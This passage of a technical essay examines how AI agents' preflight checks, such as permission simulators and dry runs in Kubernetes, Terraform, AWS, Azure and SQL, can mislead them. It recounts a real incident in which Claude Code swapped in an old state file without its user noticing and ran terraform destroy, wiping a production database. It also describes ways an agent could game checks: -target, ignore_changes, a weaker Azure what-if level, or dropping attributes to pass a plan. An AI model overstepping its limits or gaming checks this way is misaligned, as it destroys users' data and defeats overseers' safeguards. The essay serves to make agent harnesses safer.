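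`kubectl auth can-i delete persistentvolumeclaims` would then return "yes" for the whole namespace, including the production claims in it. The answer is correct about authorization, but it is a false allow for an agent checking whether the deletion will succeed. The agent can't fix this by describing the claim more fully, because the access review has no field for the labels that would trigger the rule.

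A permission check is much more useful if the administrator keeps staging and production in separate namespaces and lets the agent delete only in staging. The authorization step uses the namespace, so the agent gets "no" when it asks whether it can delete in production.

Outside authorization programs can also cause wrong answers. Kubernetes lets an administrator choose what happens when such a program fails to respond, for example within a three-second limit. With the setting `NoOpinion`, the server moves on to the next authorization module. For example, a program might block deletions in production that the cluster's role-based rules permit. If the program fails while the agent is running `can-i`, the role-based rules decide and the agent gets "yes". If the program is working again when the agent sends the deletion, the server refuses it. With the setting `Deny`, a failure during the query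 would wrongly return "no" for any action that the program would have approved.

An incomplete list from `SelfSubjectRulesReview` can cause a false deny if the agent treats a missing permission as a refusal. Outside programs can leave the list incomplete, and so can an error during evaluation, according to Kubernetes' *SubjectRulesReviewStatus*. If there was an error, the response may include an `evaluationError` field that describes it.

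Kubernetes' assurance that listed permissions are safe to rely on seems too optimistic when the server first consults an outside program that can deny requests. The list could include a deletion that the role-based rules allow but the program would block. For decisions that other software makes, Kubernetes' *SelfSubjectRulesReview* recommends `SubjectAccessReview` instead of the list.

### Google Cloud's "fail open" warning

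A live query avoids the simulator's problems but can still give a wrong answer. Google Cloud's *IAM Meta API v1* says that `testIamPermissions` may "fail open" without warning. The phrase normally describes a safeguard that lets people through when it breaks, like an electric lock that releases in a power cut. For a permission query, it would mean that a fault can make the response include a permission the caller doesn't have. Nothing in the response distinguishes this false allow from a correct answer.

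Google doesn't explain what triggers the fault or how common it is. The same warning also appears in its reference for Google Cloud's client connector service. Failing open makes sense for a web console, because nobody could work if the console hid every button during a fault. A harness that lets an agent proceed only after a successful query needs the check to fail closed.

If the caller (the person or program running the check) lacks permission to view a relevant policy, Policy Troubleshooter reports the result for that policy as "Unknown". The same can happen when a rule names a group and the caller isn't allowed to look up its members. A harness can ask a person what to do when the result is "Unknown", but it would normally proceed on a false "yes".

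The tool's standard version, unlike the beta, leaves out principal access boundary policies, which limit the resources an identity can reach. It can therefore report that access is allowed when one of these policies blocks it. An agent with a narrow role is also unlikely to get a full answer, because that requires broad rights to view policies across the organization.

### How often the answers are wrong

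There appears to be no published study of how often policy simulators or permission queries disagree with live decisions. AWS warns that results can differ but gives no rate. Akaike and timkins666 each tested a handful of cases, which is enough to show that particular errors occur but not how common they are.

An organization could measure the rate for its own virtual servers and disks on AWS by running a set of requests through the simulator, sending the same requests with the `DryRun` flag, and counting the disagreements in each direction. The result would depend heavily on the organization's policies, and might range from almost no disagreements if they use few conditions to many if they rely on tags.

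The test would also have to let the agent enter the condition values itself. If engineers entered the correct tags for every volume, the test would leave out volumes like `vol-0abc`, and the simulator would look more accurate than it is when an agent uses it.

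## How does a dry run show what an action would change?

Dry runs differ in how much of a request they execute. AWS's `DryRun` flag only checks whether the caller has permission, while a database can make the whole change and then undo it.

### The EC2 DryRun flag

EC2, AWS's service for virtual servers and their disks, has a dry-run flag that checks whether a request is permitted but doesn't show what it would change. If the caller is allowed to delete a disk, EC2 returns `DryRunOperation` whether the disk is blank or holds the only copy of a company's orders.

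AWS is inconsistent about what a `DryRunOperation` response means. AWS's *dryRun* describes the dry-run flag as a check for the required permissions. AWS's list of EC2 error codes adds that the request "would have succeeded". For another EC2 call, AWS describes the flag as verifying whether the request will succeed, with `UnauthorizedOperation` as the only other response.

The narrower description is safer to rely on, because a request can fail for reasons other than missing permissions. For example, AWS won't delete a volume while a server is using it, and neither of the two documented responses covers that case. To find out what a deletion would remove, an agent has to look up the volume separately with the `describe-volumes` command, which returns its size, tags and attachments.

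### Server-side dry runs in Kubernetes

A server-side dry run in Kubernetes continues past authorization. This helps when an admission controller blocks the deletion of any storage claim without the label `env=staging`. The agent can send the deletion itself, marked as a dry run:

```
kubectl delete pvc orders-db -n prod --dry-run=server
```

`kubectl auth can-i` returns "yes" for this claim, but the dry run also goes through the admission controllers, so the agent gets the same refusal it would get if it tried a real deletion.

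The flag adds `dryRun=All` to the request. According to Kubernetes, the server then runs every stage as normal except the last, which would save the result. It authorizes the caller, runs the admission controllers, fills in default values, merges a partial edit into the existing object and validates the outcome. It then returns the object it would have saved, with the usual status code. A dry run also returns ordinary errors, such as `AlreadyExists` when an agent tries to create an object under a name already in use.

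The returned object previews the result and can expose a mistake in the request. Suppose an agent calls the API directly to create a deployment with five copies of a program, but writes `replica: 5` instead of `replicas: 5`. By default, the API server drops a field it doesn't recognize and only sends a warning. The dry run succeeds, but the returned object has `replicas: 1`, the default. `kubectl` requests strict validation by default, so the same mistake there produces an error. `kubectl diff` uses a server-side dry run to show how an edit would change an existing object.

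Some values in the preview will probably differ from the real ones, including random names, unique identifiers, timestamps and the network addresses that the server assigns. Kubernetes also lists any field that an admission controller sets, which is a more serious limit. The preview can show that a controller would add a setting, but the agent shouldn't count on the exact value.

Kubernetes applies the same authorization rules to a dry run as to the real request, so an administrator can't let an agent preview a change, such as a deletion, without also letting it make that change.

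The client-side version, `--dry-run=client`, is much weaker. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for the feature, says it only prints the object `kubectl` would send. The object never goes through the server's authorization, defaulting or admission steps, so an agent with no permission to create a deployment can still get output with no errors. Plain `--dry-run` meant the client-side check before the server-side version existed, and the design kept that meaning for a transition period. An agent that copies plain `--dry-run` from an old script may therefore run the weaker check by mistake.

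### Admission webhooks with side effects

Administrators can write their own admission controllers as webhooks, which are separate programs that the API server calls over the network. Besides approving or rejecting requests, a webhook can change other systems, for example by recording every new group of containers in a company's billing system. If a dry run called that webhook, the company would be billed for containers that were never created.

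To prevent this, Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* requires each webhook's configuration to declare its side effects. `None` means that calling the webhook has no side effects. `NoneOnDryRun` means that the webhook may have side effects but suppresses them when the request is marked as a dry run. If a webhook that applies to the request declares neither value, the server fails the dry run without calling the webhook.

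An agent could easily misread that failure. The real request might succeed, so this is a false deny, caused by the webhook's configuration rather than the agent's request. When the feature was in beta, Kubernetes (2019) warned administrators that they might have to fix their webhooks before dry runs would work. In a cluster where nobody has fixed them, an agent can't preview certain changes.

Kubernetes' guarantee that dry runs have no side effects also depends on the developer's declaration being accurate. If a developer sets `NoneOnDryRun` but forgets to write the code that suppresses the billing entry, the dry run will create one. The built-in controllers, which all now support dry runs, needed similar care. For example, the quota controller reduces the remaining allowance as it checks a request, so the designers had to make it treat dry runs differently.

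### Terraform plans

Each Kubernetes dry run covers one request. If a file describes a new namespace and a deployment inside it, `kubectl` sends two requests, and the dry run of the deployment fails because the first dry run didn't create the namespace. Terraform's `plan` command works out a set of changes together, including their order.

Terraform's dry run, `terraform plan`, uses three sources: the configuration, which describes the resources somebody wants; a state file, which records the resources Terraform manages and their attributes when it last checked; and the live resources that exist now. According to *terraform plan command*, by Terraform's maker HashiCorp, the command first reads the live resources to update the state. It then compares the configuration with that state and proposes actions that would make the resources match the configuration.

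Suppose an agent edits one line of a configuration to move a disk to a different AWS availability zone, which is a separate group of data centers. The important part of the plan would look like this:

```
-/+ resource "aws_ebs_volume" "orders" {
  ~ availability_zone = "us-east-1a" -> "us-east-1b" # forces replacement
  ~ id                = "vol-0abc" -> (known after apply)
```

The symbol `-/+` means Terraform would destroy the volume and then create another, because AWS can't move a disk between zones. The new identifier is "known after apply" because AWS assigns it when it creates the disk. So a one-word edit would delete `vol-0abc`, and the new disk would be blank unless the configuration specifies a snapshot to copy. Neither of the previous mechanisms could show this, since the agent never asked to delete anything. But the plan doesn't show the orders stored on the old disk, so the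 reader has to know that replacing a disk loses its contents.

A harness can detect replacements without relying on the model to recognize a symbol. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* shows how to convert a saved plan to JSON, which the harness can read. A replacement appears as the actions `["delete","create"]`, with a reason such as `replace_because_cannot_update`, and a separate field lists the values that aren't known yet. The harness could hold any plan that contains "delete" until a person approves it. Passing the JSON to the model requires care, because a saved plan contains passwords and other sensitive values in plain text, even when Terraform hides them on screen.

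With the command's optional `-detailed-exitcode` setting, a successful plan that contains changes returns the code 2, while an error returns 1. A harness that treats every nonzero code as a failure would reject any plan with changes.

Some options make a plan less complete. With `-refresh=false`, Terraform relies on its records instead of checking the live resources, which is faster but can produce an incorrect plan. With `-target`, it considers only the chosen resources and their dependencies. HashiCorp recommends that option only for exceptional circumstances. An agent that hits an error in one part of a configuration could use `-target` to leave that part out and get an error-free plan for the rest.

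Planning mostly requires permission to read, so an administrator can give one process a read-only credential for planning and another process a credential that allows changes. Kubernetes' dry runs don't allow this arrangement.

A plan can also list more changes than Terraform ends up making. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a case in which Terraform has to change one resource before it looks up a fact, such as the newest disk image. Terraform can't determine beforehand whether the result will differ, so it marks every resource that uses the result for a possible update. Some of those updates may not happen when Terraform applies the plan.

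### CloudFormation change sets and Azure what-if

CloudFormation, AWS's own tool for creating resources from a written template, manages those resources in groups called stacks. Its equivalent of a plan is a change set. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* explains that a change set previews whether an update would delete or replace any critical resources, and that CloudFormation makes the changes only when someone executes the change set.

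CloudFormation also runs some checks while it creates the change set. It treats syntax errors in a resource's properties and name conflicts as failures, but it only issues a warning if the update would delete a storage bucket that still has files in it, since a person could empty the bucket first. An agent therefore has to read the warnings as well as the overall status. Even with no warning, the deletion can fail, because CloudFormation checks whether the bucket has files but not whether its policy forbids deletion.

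Like Terraform, CloudFormation can't know some values in advance. In one case from AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks*, a setting refers to another resource that CloudFormation will replace only under some conditions. CloudFormation labels the change "Dynamic" because it can't determine whether the referenced value will change. In another example, someone uses an input parameter to change a server's purpose tag from "testing" to "production", and the change set contains two entries for this one edit. A harness that judges an update's risk by counting entries would count the edit twice.

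Azure's equivalent is what-if. It compares a template with the live resources and lists what Azure would create, modify or delete, down to individual properties. The result depends on the deployment mode, because complete mode deletes any resource in the resource group that isn't in the template, while incremental mode, the default, leaves it alone. The agent has to preview in the mode it will deploy in, or the preview may leave out every deletion.

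What-if also lets the caller choose how much to validate:

- `Provider`, the default, validates the template and its resources and checks that the caller has permission to deploy them.
- `ProviderNoRbac` performs the same validation but requires only permission to read each resource. (RBAC stands for role-based access control.)
- `Template` checks only the template's syntax and structure, without any permission checks.

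The middle level, `ProviderNoRbac`, suits an agent with a read-only credential. But an agent that gets a permission error at the default level could hide the error by switching to `ProviderNoRbac`, and the deployment would still fail. A harness that accepts what-if results as evidence should therefore record the level too. Microsoft also acknowledges that what-if can report changes that won't happen. For example, it may list a property as deleted because the template doesn't set it, even though Azure will fill in the default again.

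### Rolling back a database transaction

Databases offer a preview that doesn't depend on prediction. A transaction is a group of statements that take effect together or not at all. An agent working with PostgreSQL, a common database, could preview the removal of old customers like this:

```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2020-01-01';
SELECT count(*) FROM invoices;
ROLLBACK;
```

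The database actually deletes the rows, but only within the transaction, so other users still see them. `ROLLBACK` then discards the change. The response to the second line includes the exact number of customers deleted. That number excludes any invoices that the database's rules delete along with the customers. The third line counts the remaining invoices, and the agent can compare that count with an earlier one to measure this side effect. The preview also tests permission, since the database has to authorize the real statement.

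Running a change and rolling it back has drawbacks that a plan doesn't. The database locks the deleted rows until the rollback, so a preview on a busy table can make other users wait. The rollback doesn't reset automatic numbering, and if the deletion triggers a program that sends an email, it can't unsend the email. Some databases also postpone certain consistency checks until the transaction commits, so a preview skips them because it never commits.

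The larger risk for an agent is that the transaction may not be in force. MySQL, another common database, commits automatically when it drops a table, so a later `ROLLBACK` doesn't restore the table as it would in PostgreSQL. If the agent's harness opens a new connection for each tool call, the connection that received `BEGIN` has already closed when the next call runs `DELETE`, and the deletion is permanent. The agent should send the whole sequence in one call, or test the commands on a copy of the database.

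### How far each mechanism goes

| Mechanism | Stages reached | Permission tested | Effects listed | What success leaves open, according to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes client-side dry run | None on the server | No | Prints the object it would send | Everything the server decides |
| EC2 `DryRun` | Authorization | Yes | No | AWS's descriptions conflict |
| Terraform plan | Comparison with live resources | Mostly permission to read | Yes, for resources Terraform manages | Resource limits, duplicate names, API errors, later changes |
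| CloudFormation change set | Comparison and some validation | Permission to create the change set and read resources | Yes | Whether "Dynamic" values will change, whether a policy blocks a bucket's deletion |
| Azure what-if | Comparison and a chosen level of validation | Depends on the level | Yes | Whether every listed property change will happen |
| Kubernetes server-side dry run | Authorization, admission and validation | Yes | Returns the resulting object | Generated values and fields set by admission controllers |
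| SQL rollback | Execution without a commit | Yes | Row counts and whatever the agent queries | Consistency checks that the database postpones until the commit |

The order reflects how much of the real request each mechanism processes, but processing more of it doesn't necessarily make the preview more useful. For example, a Kubernetes dry run goes through more stages than a Terraform plan, but only the plan would show that editing one line replaces a disk.

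### Plans as a test of correctness

Researchers who study how well models write infrastructure code often use `terraform plan` to judge the results, because deployment is slow and costs money, and testing a bad repair could damage a live system.

*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) uses plans to score an agent called NSync. NSync handles drift, which occurs when somebody changes a cloud resource by hand and the Terraform configuration no longer matches it. The agent reads the log of API calls, works out what changed and edits the configuration to match.

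To create each of 372 test cases, the team wrote a modified configuration, deployed it and kept the resulting state as the correct answer. They then ran `terraform plan` on the agent's repaired configuration against that state. A repair counted as correct if the plan listed only imports, which bring existing resources under Terraform's management. On average, NSync succeeded in 80% of cases with one attempt, compared with 49% for an off-the-shelf Claude agent. With three attempts, at least one of which had to succeed, the rates were 97% and 71%.

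An empty plan is good evidence in this experiment because the team already had the right answer to compare with. In ordinary use, it shows only that the configuration matches the resources Terraform manages. Yang and colleagues point out that Terraform can't detect a server that someone created outside it. An agent could also get an empty plan by adding Terraform's `ignore_changes` setting, which hides a difference without resolving it.

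The team found ordinary plans much less helpful for guiding a repair. Terraform treats the old configuration as correct, so if an engineer has enlarged a server during an emergency, the plan would shrink it again. An agent that applied this valid plan would undo the emergency fix. NSync instead gets a shorter report that lists only the resources that have drifted and where they appear in the code.

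Planning can reveal problems that simpler tests miss. `terraform validate` checks a configuration's syntax and attributes without consulting live resources. In *TerraProbe* (2026), a small Gemini model wrote 96 repairs for security problems in Terraform code. 87 of them passed `validate`, but only 38 produced a successful plan.

A failed plan doesn't necessarily mean bad code, though. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) had seven models write 510 configurations each. Of the 413 that passed validation but failed to plan, 346 failed because an input variable had no value. A person would normally supply these values separately, so the test penalized models for a fairly common way of writing Terraform. Planning rates can also mislead because they count only configurations that passed validation. CodeLlama 13B, a small older model, had the highest planning rate at 94%, but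 only 132 of its configurations had passed validation. GPT-5.4 had a planning rate of 73%, but about 435 of its configurations had passed validation, so it produced more than twice as many that passed both tests.

A successful plan can also describe the wrong infrastructure. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) added a third test after validation and planning, which uses a set of rules to check whether the configuration does what the task required. GPT-5.4 wrote configurations for 186 tasks, and 144 passed planning, but 28 of those, about one in five, failed the third test.

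That figure probably overstates the number of real mistakes. Jouini examined 14 similar rejections of output from another model, GPT-4o, and found that 11 disappeared when the model could read the rules. Many of the rules required particular resource names that the task didn't mention. Still, `terraform plan` could not have detected any of the mismatches, because it compares the configuration with the cloud, not with the request.

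If a system rewards a model for passing the plan, the model may leave out the difficult parts. *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026) instructs its model to "favor a plan-clean configuration over completeness". After a failure, the model gets a second prompt with instructions to fix the error and drop any unsupported attributes, while preserving the user's intent where possible. The model should drop attributes it invented, but if it drops a backup setting because it got the name wrong, the plan will pass and the database will have no backups.

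### Plans that pass and deployments that fail

None of these studies reports how often a configuration passes `terraform plan` and then fails to deploy, and no published figure seems to exist. Jouini calls the three tests strong proxies but not a complete test of deployment. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) doesn't deploy its generated CloudFormation templates either, and runs unit tests on them instead because deploying takes time and resources. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) does concern deployment, and Jouini reports that feeding errors back to the model, for up to 25 attempts, substantially improved its results. But it used CloudFormation, so its results can't give a failure rate for Terraform plans.

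The causes of these failures are better known than their frequency. HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* lists network errors, bugs, changes made outside Terraform, duplicate names and resource limits. A plan can easily miss the last two because the cloud provider may not check them until it receives the request to create the resource. They also depend on the account, so a configuration that deploys in an empty test account can fail in a production account that has already reached its server limit.

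An error that a dry run misses can do more damage when the change replaces a resource than when it adds one. johnoct (2026) describes a production outage that followed a clean Terraform plan containing a replacement. Terraform destroyed the old resource but couldn't create the new one because it violated a constraint. The service then had neither, and the engineer had to recover by hand. If the same error had occurred while adding a new resource, the old one would still have been running.

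Terraform's `create_before_destroy` setting reverses the default order, creating the replacement before destroying the old resource, so the old resource survives if creation fails. The setting doesn't work for resources that can't coexist with their replacements, for example when both need the same name. For those, a harness could require a tested backup before it lets an agent apply a replacement, even if the plan shows no problems.

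## What does a dry run leave out?

A dry run can be right about every stage it reaches and still leave out most of the damage. It can omit what other programs do after the system saves the change, and effects on systems the tool doesn't track. If it starts from a wrong record of what exists, even the changes it lists may be misleading.

### Reactions after the change

Suppose an agent is about to delete a Kubernetes namespace called `staging` and tries a server-side dry run first:

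```
$ kubectl delete namespace staging --dry-run=server
namespace "staging" deleted (server dry run)
```

When an agent dry-runs the deletion of a Kubernetes namespace, the output names only the namespace. The real command also deletes everything in it, as Kubernetes' *Share a Cluster with Namespaces* warns, and the deletion continues after the server has responded.

Programs called controllers do this work by comparing the cluster's current state with the desired state and acting on any difference. According to *What is a Controller* in the manual for Kubebuilder, a toolkit for writing them, controllers run after the server has written an object to storage, so a dry run doesn't trigger them.

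If the namespace contains a database, the real deletion can go like this:

1. The API server marks the namespace as `Terminating` and responds to the caller.
2. A controller lists everything in the namespace and deletes it, including the database's storage claim, `orders-db`.
3. If a pod is still using the claim, the claim remains until the pod is gone.
4. Kubernetes releases the volume behind the claim and looks up its reclaim policy, a setting that determines what happens to the disk.
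5. If the policy is `Delete`, a storage driver deletes the disk at the cloud provider. If it is `Retain`, the disk and its data remain.

According to Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes*, when the cluster creates a disk automatically to meet a claim, the reclaim policy is `Delete` unless an administrator has changed it. So the agent can delete the disk with a command that names only a namespace. Listing the namespace's contents first wouldn't show the volume, because volumes belong to the whole cluster.

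The third step can mislead an agent that checks its work afterwards. If the agent deletes only the claim while the database is running, the claim stays in the `Terminating` state and the database keeps working, so the deletion looks harmless. When someone later stops the pod, Kubernetes deletes both the claim and the disk.

The result can also depend on the version of Kubernetes. Before version 1.31, if someone deleted a volume object before its claim, the cluster ignored the `Delete` policy and the disk remained until someone removed it by hand (Kubernetes, 2024). Since version 1.31, clusters with a recent enough storage driver delete the disk whichever object is deleted first. The same two commands can therefore leave a disk behind on an old cluster and destroy it on a new one, even though their dry runs look the same on both.

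Smaller deletions can also trigger further deletions. Many Kubernetes objects carry an owner reference, which names the object they depend on. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* explains that by default the server deletes an owner immediately and a controller removes its dependents in the background. The caller can also choose to leave the dependents in place. A dry run of deleting a deployment names only the deployment in both cases, although the default stops the application and leaving the dependents in place keeps it running.

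Administrators often use a Kubernetes object called a StatefulSet to run databases and other programs that need lasting storage. Deleting a StatefulSet normally leaves its storage claims in place. *KEP-1847*, a Kubernetes design document, adds an option to delete the claims too, after which the reclaim policy determines what happens to the disks. An agent that has safely deleted StatefulSets in one cluster could lose data by doing the same in another.

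An object that passes a dry run can also go wrong after it is created. If an agent creates an object whose owner is in a different namespace, Kubernetes treats the owner as absent and may delete the new object. The dry run would probably succeed, because the object is well formed. A misspelled container image name would normally pass too, and cause an error only when the cluster tried to download the image.

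### Effects outside the tool's records

Some controllers change things outside the cluster. Kubernetes' *Controllers* mentions one that adds servers when the cluster needs them. If an agent asks for 500 copies of a program instead of 5, the dry run returns an object containing the number 500. It doesn't show that the controller may then add dozens of rented servers, or what they will cost.

Other effects happen in systems that have no connection to the tool. A Terraform plan covers the resources in one project, so if an agent removes a message queue, the plan shows one deletion. It can't list another team's program that reads from the same queue, and that team will find out when the program fails. Emails are easy to miss for the same reason. A preview of a script that removes 400 customer accounts might list every account correctly without showing that a separate program emails customers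 when their accounts close.

Caches can make the timing of a change matter. When an agent moves a website to a new server, the plan might show it updating the address in the domain's record and deleting the old server. But computers across the internet keep copies of the old address, sometimes for hours. Until those copies expire, some visitors' browsers will keep trying to reach the deleted server.

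Backups are probably the most serious omission, because people rely on them to undo a mistaken deletion. In the PocketOS incident, deleting one volume also left the company without access to that volume's backups. Two months earlier, another company had lost access to its backups in much the same way, after a preview had gone wrong for a different reason.

### The DataTalks.Club incident

DataTalks.Club offers courses in data engineering and machine learning. Late on 26 February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the infrastructure behind its course platform, including a database with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Alexey Grigorev, the founder, describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his newsletter alexeyondata. He gives more detail in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

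Grigorev was moving a new website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform, although Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate. He then let the agent run `terraform plan` and `terraform apply` instead of reviewing the plan himself. The plan listed about 100 resources to create, when he expected five or six. He had set the agent to skip permission prompts, so it was already creating them while he was still taking in the number.

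The cause was a missing state file, which Terraform stores on the user's machine by default, according to HashiCorp's *State*. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the file was still on the old one, though he thought it was in AWS's online storage. Without the file, Terraform planned as if production didn't exist.

Refreshing the state before the plan didn't help, because a refresh only looks up objects listed in the state file, and this one was empty. The plan correctly showed that `apply` would try to create about 100 resources, but it was misleading because it didn't show that about 95 of them would duplicate resources already in production.

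Grigorev stopped the process after Terraform had created some of the duplicates. He asked the agent to find and delete only those, using AWS's command-line tool. In the interview, he recalls telling it not to touch production and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the resources. The agent then, without him noticing, unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the production resources.

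The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, saying this would be cleaner and simpler than deleting resources through AWS's tool. That seemed logical to Grigorev, since Terraform had created the duplicates, and he let it run. But the command removes everything the Terraform project manages, which now included production. It deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the cluster that ran the application.

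According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, the agent ran the last command to prepare for setting everything up again correctly, but in Grigorev's own account, it was still cleaning up duplicates.

A preview would have been useful at some points and misleading at others:

| Step | Contents of the state file | What a preview showed or would have shown |
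|---|---|---|
| `terraform apply` on the new computer | Nothing | About 100 creations, with no sign that production existed |
| Deleting duplicates with AWS's tool | Probably the duplicates | No Terraform preview of these commands, only a list that the agent compiled itself |
| `terraform destroy` after the agent unpacked the archive | Production | Deletion of the production database, network and application cluster |

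The last step had no preview, though one was readily available. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* explains that `terraform plan -destroy` lists the proposed deletions without carrying them out. `terraform destroy` itself normally shows the list and waits for approval. Spacelift, which sells infrastructure software, notes that the `-auto-approve` option skips the wait. In his timeline, Grigorev blames "a Terraform auto-approve command", so the approval step appears to have been off.

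The restored state file was older, but that would hardly have affected this preview. The file contained the identifiers of the real production resources, so Terraform could have refreshed everything else. An outdated state file that still has these identifiers is much easier to correct than an empty one.

Grigorev might still have missed the warning. The duplicates came from the same configuration as production, so many entries would have had the same labels whether the list showed duplicates or production. He could have noticed that the list was long even though the agent had already deleted many of the duplicates, or that the identifiers didn't match the resources the agent had found earlier. A harness could check the identifiers automatically and reject any destroy plan that contains one missing from the approved list.

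Even a careful reading of the Terraform plan would probably not have revealed the threat to the backups. AWS took a snapshot of the database every night, and Grigorev expected to restore the latest one. He didn't know that deleting the database would also delete its automated snapshots. Terraform didn't manage them as separate resources, so a plan would not have listed them. AWS support said the request had clearly told AWS to delete everything, so the database's settings may have contained a hint, but only a reader who knew what it meant would have understood the risk.

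AWS still had one snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his account. He upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS restored the snapshot about a day after the deletion. One table in it had 1,943,200 rows. He has since moved the state file to online storage, turned on deletion protection, and set up backups that don't depend on the database or on Terraform. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

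### Dry-run flags that don't stop the action

A flag with "dry run" in its name doesn't guarantee a dry run. Besides `client` and `server`, the flag in `kubectl` accepts the value `none`, which makes the command run for real. If a harness approved any command containing the text `--dry-run`, it would approve this one:

```
kubectl delete namespace prod --dry-run=none
```

Programs that call the API directly can make a similar mistake. According to the Kubernetes design document, an empty dry-run parameter leaves the normal behavior in place, so a program that fills in the parameter from a blank variable could send a real deletion.

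Tools can also honor the dry-run flag only in part. Red Hat Bugzilla's *evacuate pods by node-selector with dry-run option can not list correct pods* (2019) describes a command that drains a server by moving its pods elsewhere before maintenance. In a dry run, the command reported that the server would stop accepting new pods, but it didn't list the three running pods it would evict. A developer confirmed that the code skipped the listing in dry-run mode. From that output, an agent could have concluded that the command would not interrupt anything.

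Test software can have the same fault. Palmer's *make fake client delete operations honor dry run opt* proposed a fix for a fake Kubernetes client, which developers use in place of a real cluster. Without the fix, a dry-run deletion would presumably have removed the object from the fake cluster. It would be more dangerous if the test software honored the flag and the real tool ignored it, because a team could see its dry runs work in testing before connecting the agent to the real tool.

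Scripts that combine several tools are especially prone to this. Here is a short cleanup script:

```
if [ "$1" = "--dry-run" ]; then FLAG="--dry-run=server"; fi
kubectl delete namespace staging $FLAG
aws s3 rm s3://staging-uploads --recursive
```

When an agent runs one script with `--dry-run`, the script previews its first deletion but then actually deletes uploaded files from an AWS bucket. This deletion is permanent unless the bucket keeps old versions. The AWS command has its own preview option, spelled `--dryrun`, but the script's author forgot to add it.

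The agent should read a script before trusting its dry-run flag. For an unfamiliar tool whose code it can't read, a credential without permission to delete is safer, because any deletion the tool attempts despite the flag will fail. But a server-side dry run of a deletion in Kubernetes will also fail with that credential, because it requires the same permissions as the real request.

### What a fuller preview would need

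Some of the later effects are predictable from information that the system already has. Before deleting the claim `orders-db`, an agent could look up the volume behind it and then that volume's reclaim policy:

```
kubectl get pvc orders-db -n prod \
  -o jsonpath='{.spec.volumeName}'
kubectl get pv VOLUME_NAME \
  -o jsonpath='{.spec.persistentVolumeReclaimPolicy}'
```

If the second command returns `Delete`, the agent should expect to lose the disk. An agent with access to only one namespace may not have permission to run that command, because the command reads a cluster-wide object.

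An agent can also read owner references in advance. Kubernetes' *Use Cascading Deletion in a Cluster* shows how to find the reference on a pod. But the references are stored only on the dependents, so a preview would have to search every type of object for references to the one the agent wants to delete, then repeat the search for each object it found. Running `kubectl get all` isn't enough, because it omits storage claims and secrets, among other things.

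Predicting what controllers will do is harder. Organizations can add their own controllers, and each can respond to another's changes. Kubernetes requires admission webhooks to declare whether they have side effects, but it has no equivalent declaration for controllers. A complete preview would need a prediction from every relevant controller, matched to the version in use, and a list of the outside services that depend on each object.

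A harness would also need to check the dry run's inputs. In the DataTalks.Club case, it could have compared Terraform's state file with a separate inventory of the AWS account. An empty state file for a project that was supposed to manage a running database would have been a good reason to stop before showing anyone a plan.

### Trying the change on a clone

An agent can run the real command on a clone, which is a working copy of the system. Controllers then react, garbage collection runs, and the agent can see what disappears.

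A clone's main advantage over a preview is that it can reveal effects nobody thought to look for. Grigorev didn't know that AWS deletes a database's automated backups along with the database, so he would have had no reason to build that into a preview. He could have seen it happen by deleting a cloned database with its own automated backups.

Clones cost more, but not always much more. Since the incident, Grigorev has used an automated process to restore a copy of the production database every night, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. The process runs a simple query to confirm that the copy works, stops the copy so that he pays only for storage, and deletes the previous day's copy. He built this to test his backups and to have a standby database, but a similar copy could be used to try out an agent's changes to the database. Testing `terraform destroy` would also require a copy of the network,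 load balancers and application.

The copy also contains real people's data, so it needs the same protection as the original. And it has to be isolated from outside services, or deleting 400 accounts in the copy could email 400 real customers. A stand-in email service that records messages without delivering them prevents this and gives the agent an exact list of the emails the deletion would send. But somebody has to build a stand-in for each outside service, and any service they overlook will either be missing from the test or receive real requests from it.

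Differences in configuration can also hide effects. A restored copy of a database may have different backup settings from the original. If automated backups are off in the copy, deleting it won't show what deleting the production database would do to its backups.

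## Can permission or state change between the check and the action?

The system can change between an agent's preflight check and the action that relies on it, causing a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. The Linux manual warns about the same problem with `access()`.

Suppose a manager has approved an agent's request to delete the volume `vol-0abc`, and the company records approvals in its ticket system:

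| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent looks up the approval and finds that it is valid |
| 1 s | The model starts working out its next tool call |
| 6 s | The manager learns that the volume holds customer data and withdraws the approval |
| 10 s | The agent sends the deletion, and AWS deletes the volume |

AWS accepts the request because the agent's role still allows it to delete volumes, and AWS doesn't check the company's ticket system. If the manager had removed the permission from the role instead, AWS would normally have refused, because it checks permissions when each request arrives. An outdated answer to a permission query is often just a nuisance for this reason. The dangerous cases involve facts that the platform doesn't check again, such as a person's approval, the contents of a disk or the list of changes in a plan.

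A script may act milliseconds after its check, but a model often takes several seconds to choose an action. If a person has to approve the action, it can come hours after the check.

### Checking again just before acting

The agent could check the approval again at 9.9 seconds. That would catch the withdrawal in this example, but it would miss one at 9.95 seconds.

A shorter gap between the check and the action still helps with accidental changes. If a relevant change happens about once an hour, one would fall within a 10-second gap for roughly one action in 360. With a 0.13-second gap, that drops to roughly one in 28,000.

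Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) achieved a reduction of about that size for agents that operate a web browser in *Atomicity for Agents*. They first tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. In one task, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it, then changes to $700 before the agent clicks. All ten agents failed every case in which a price or stock level changed or a time limit expired. Three handled layout changes because they select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen.

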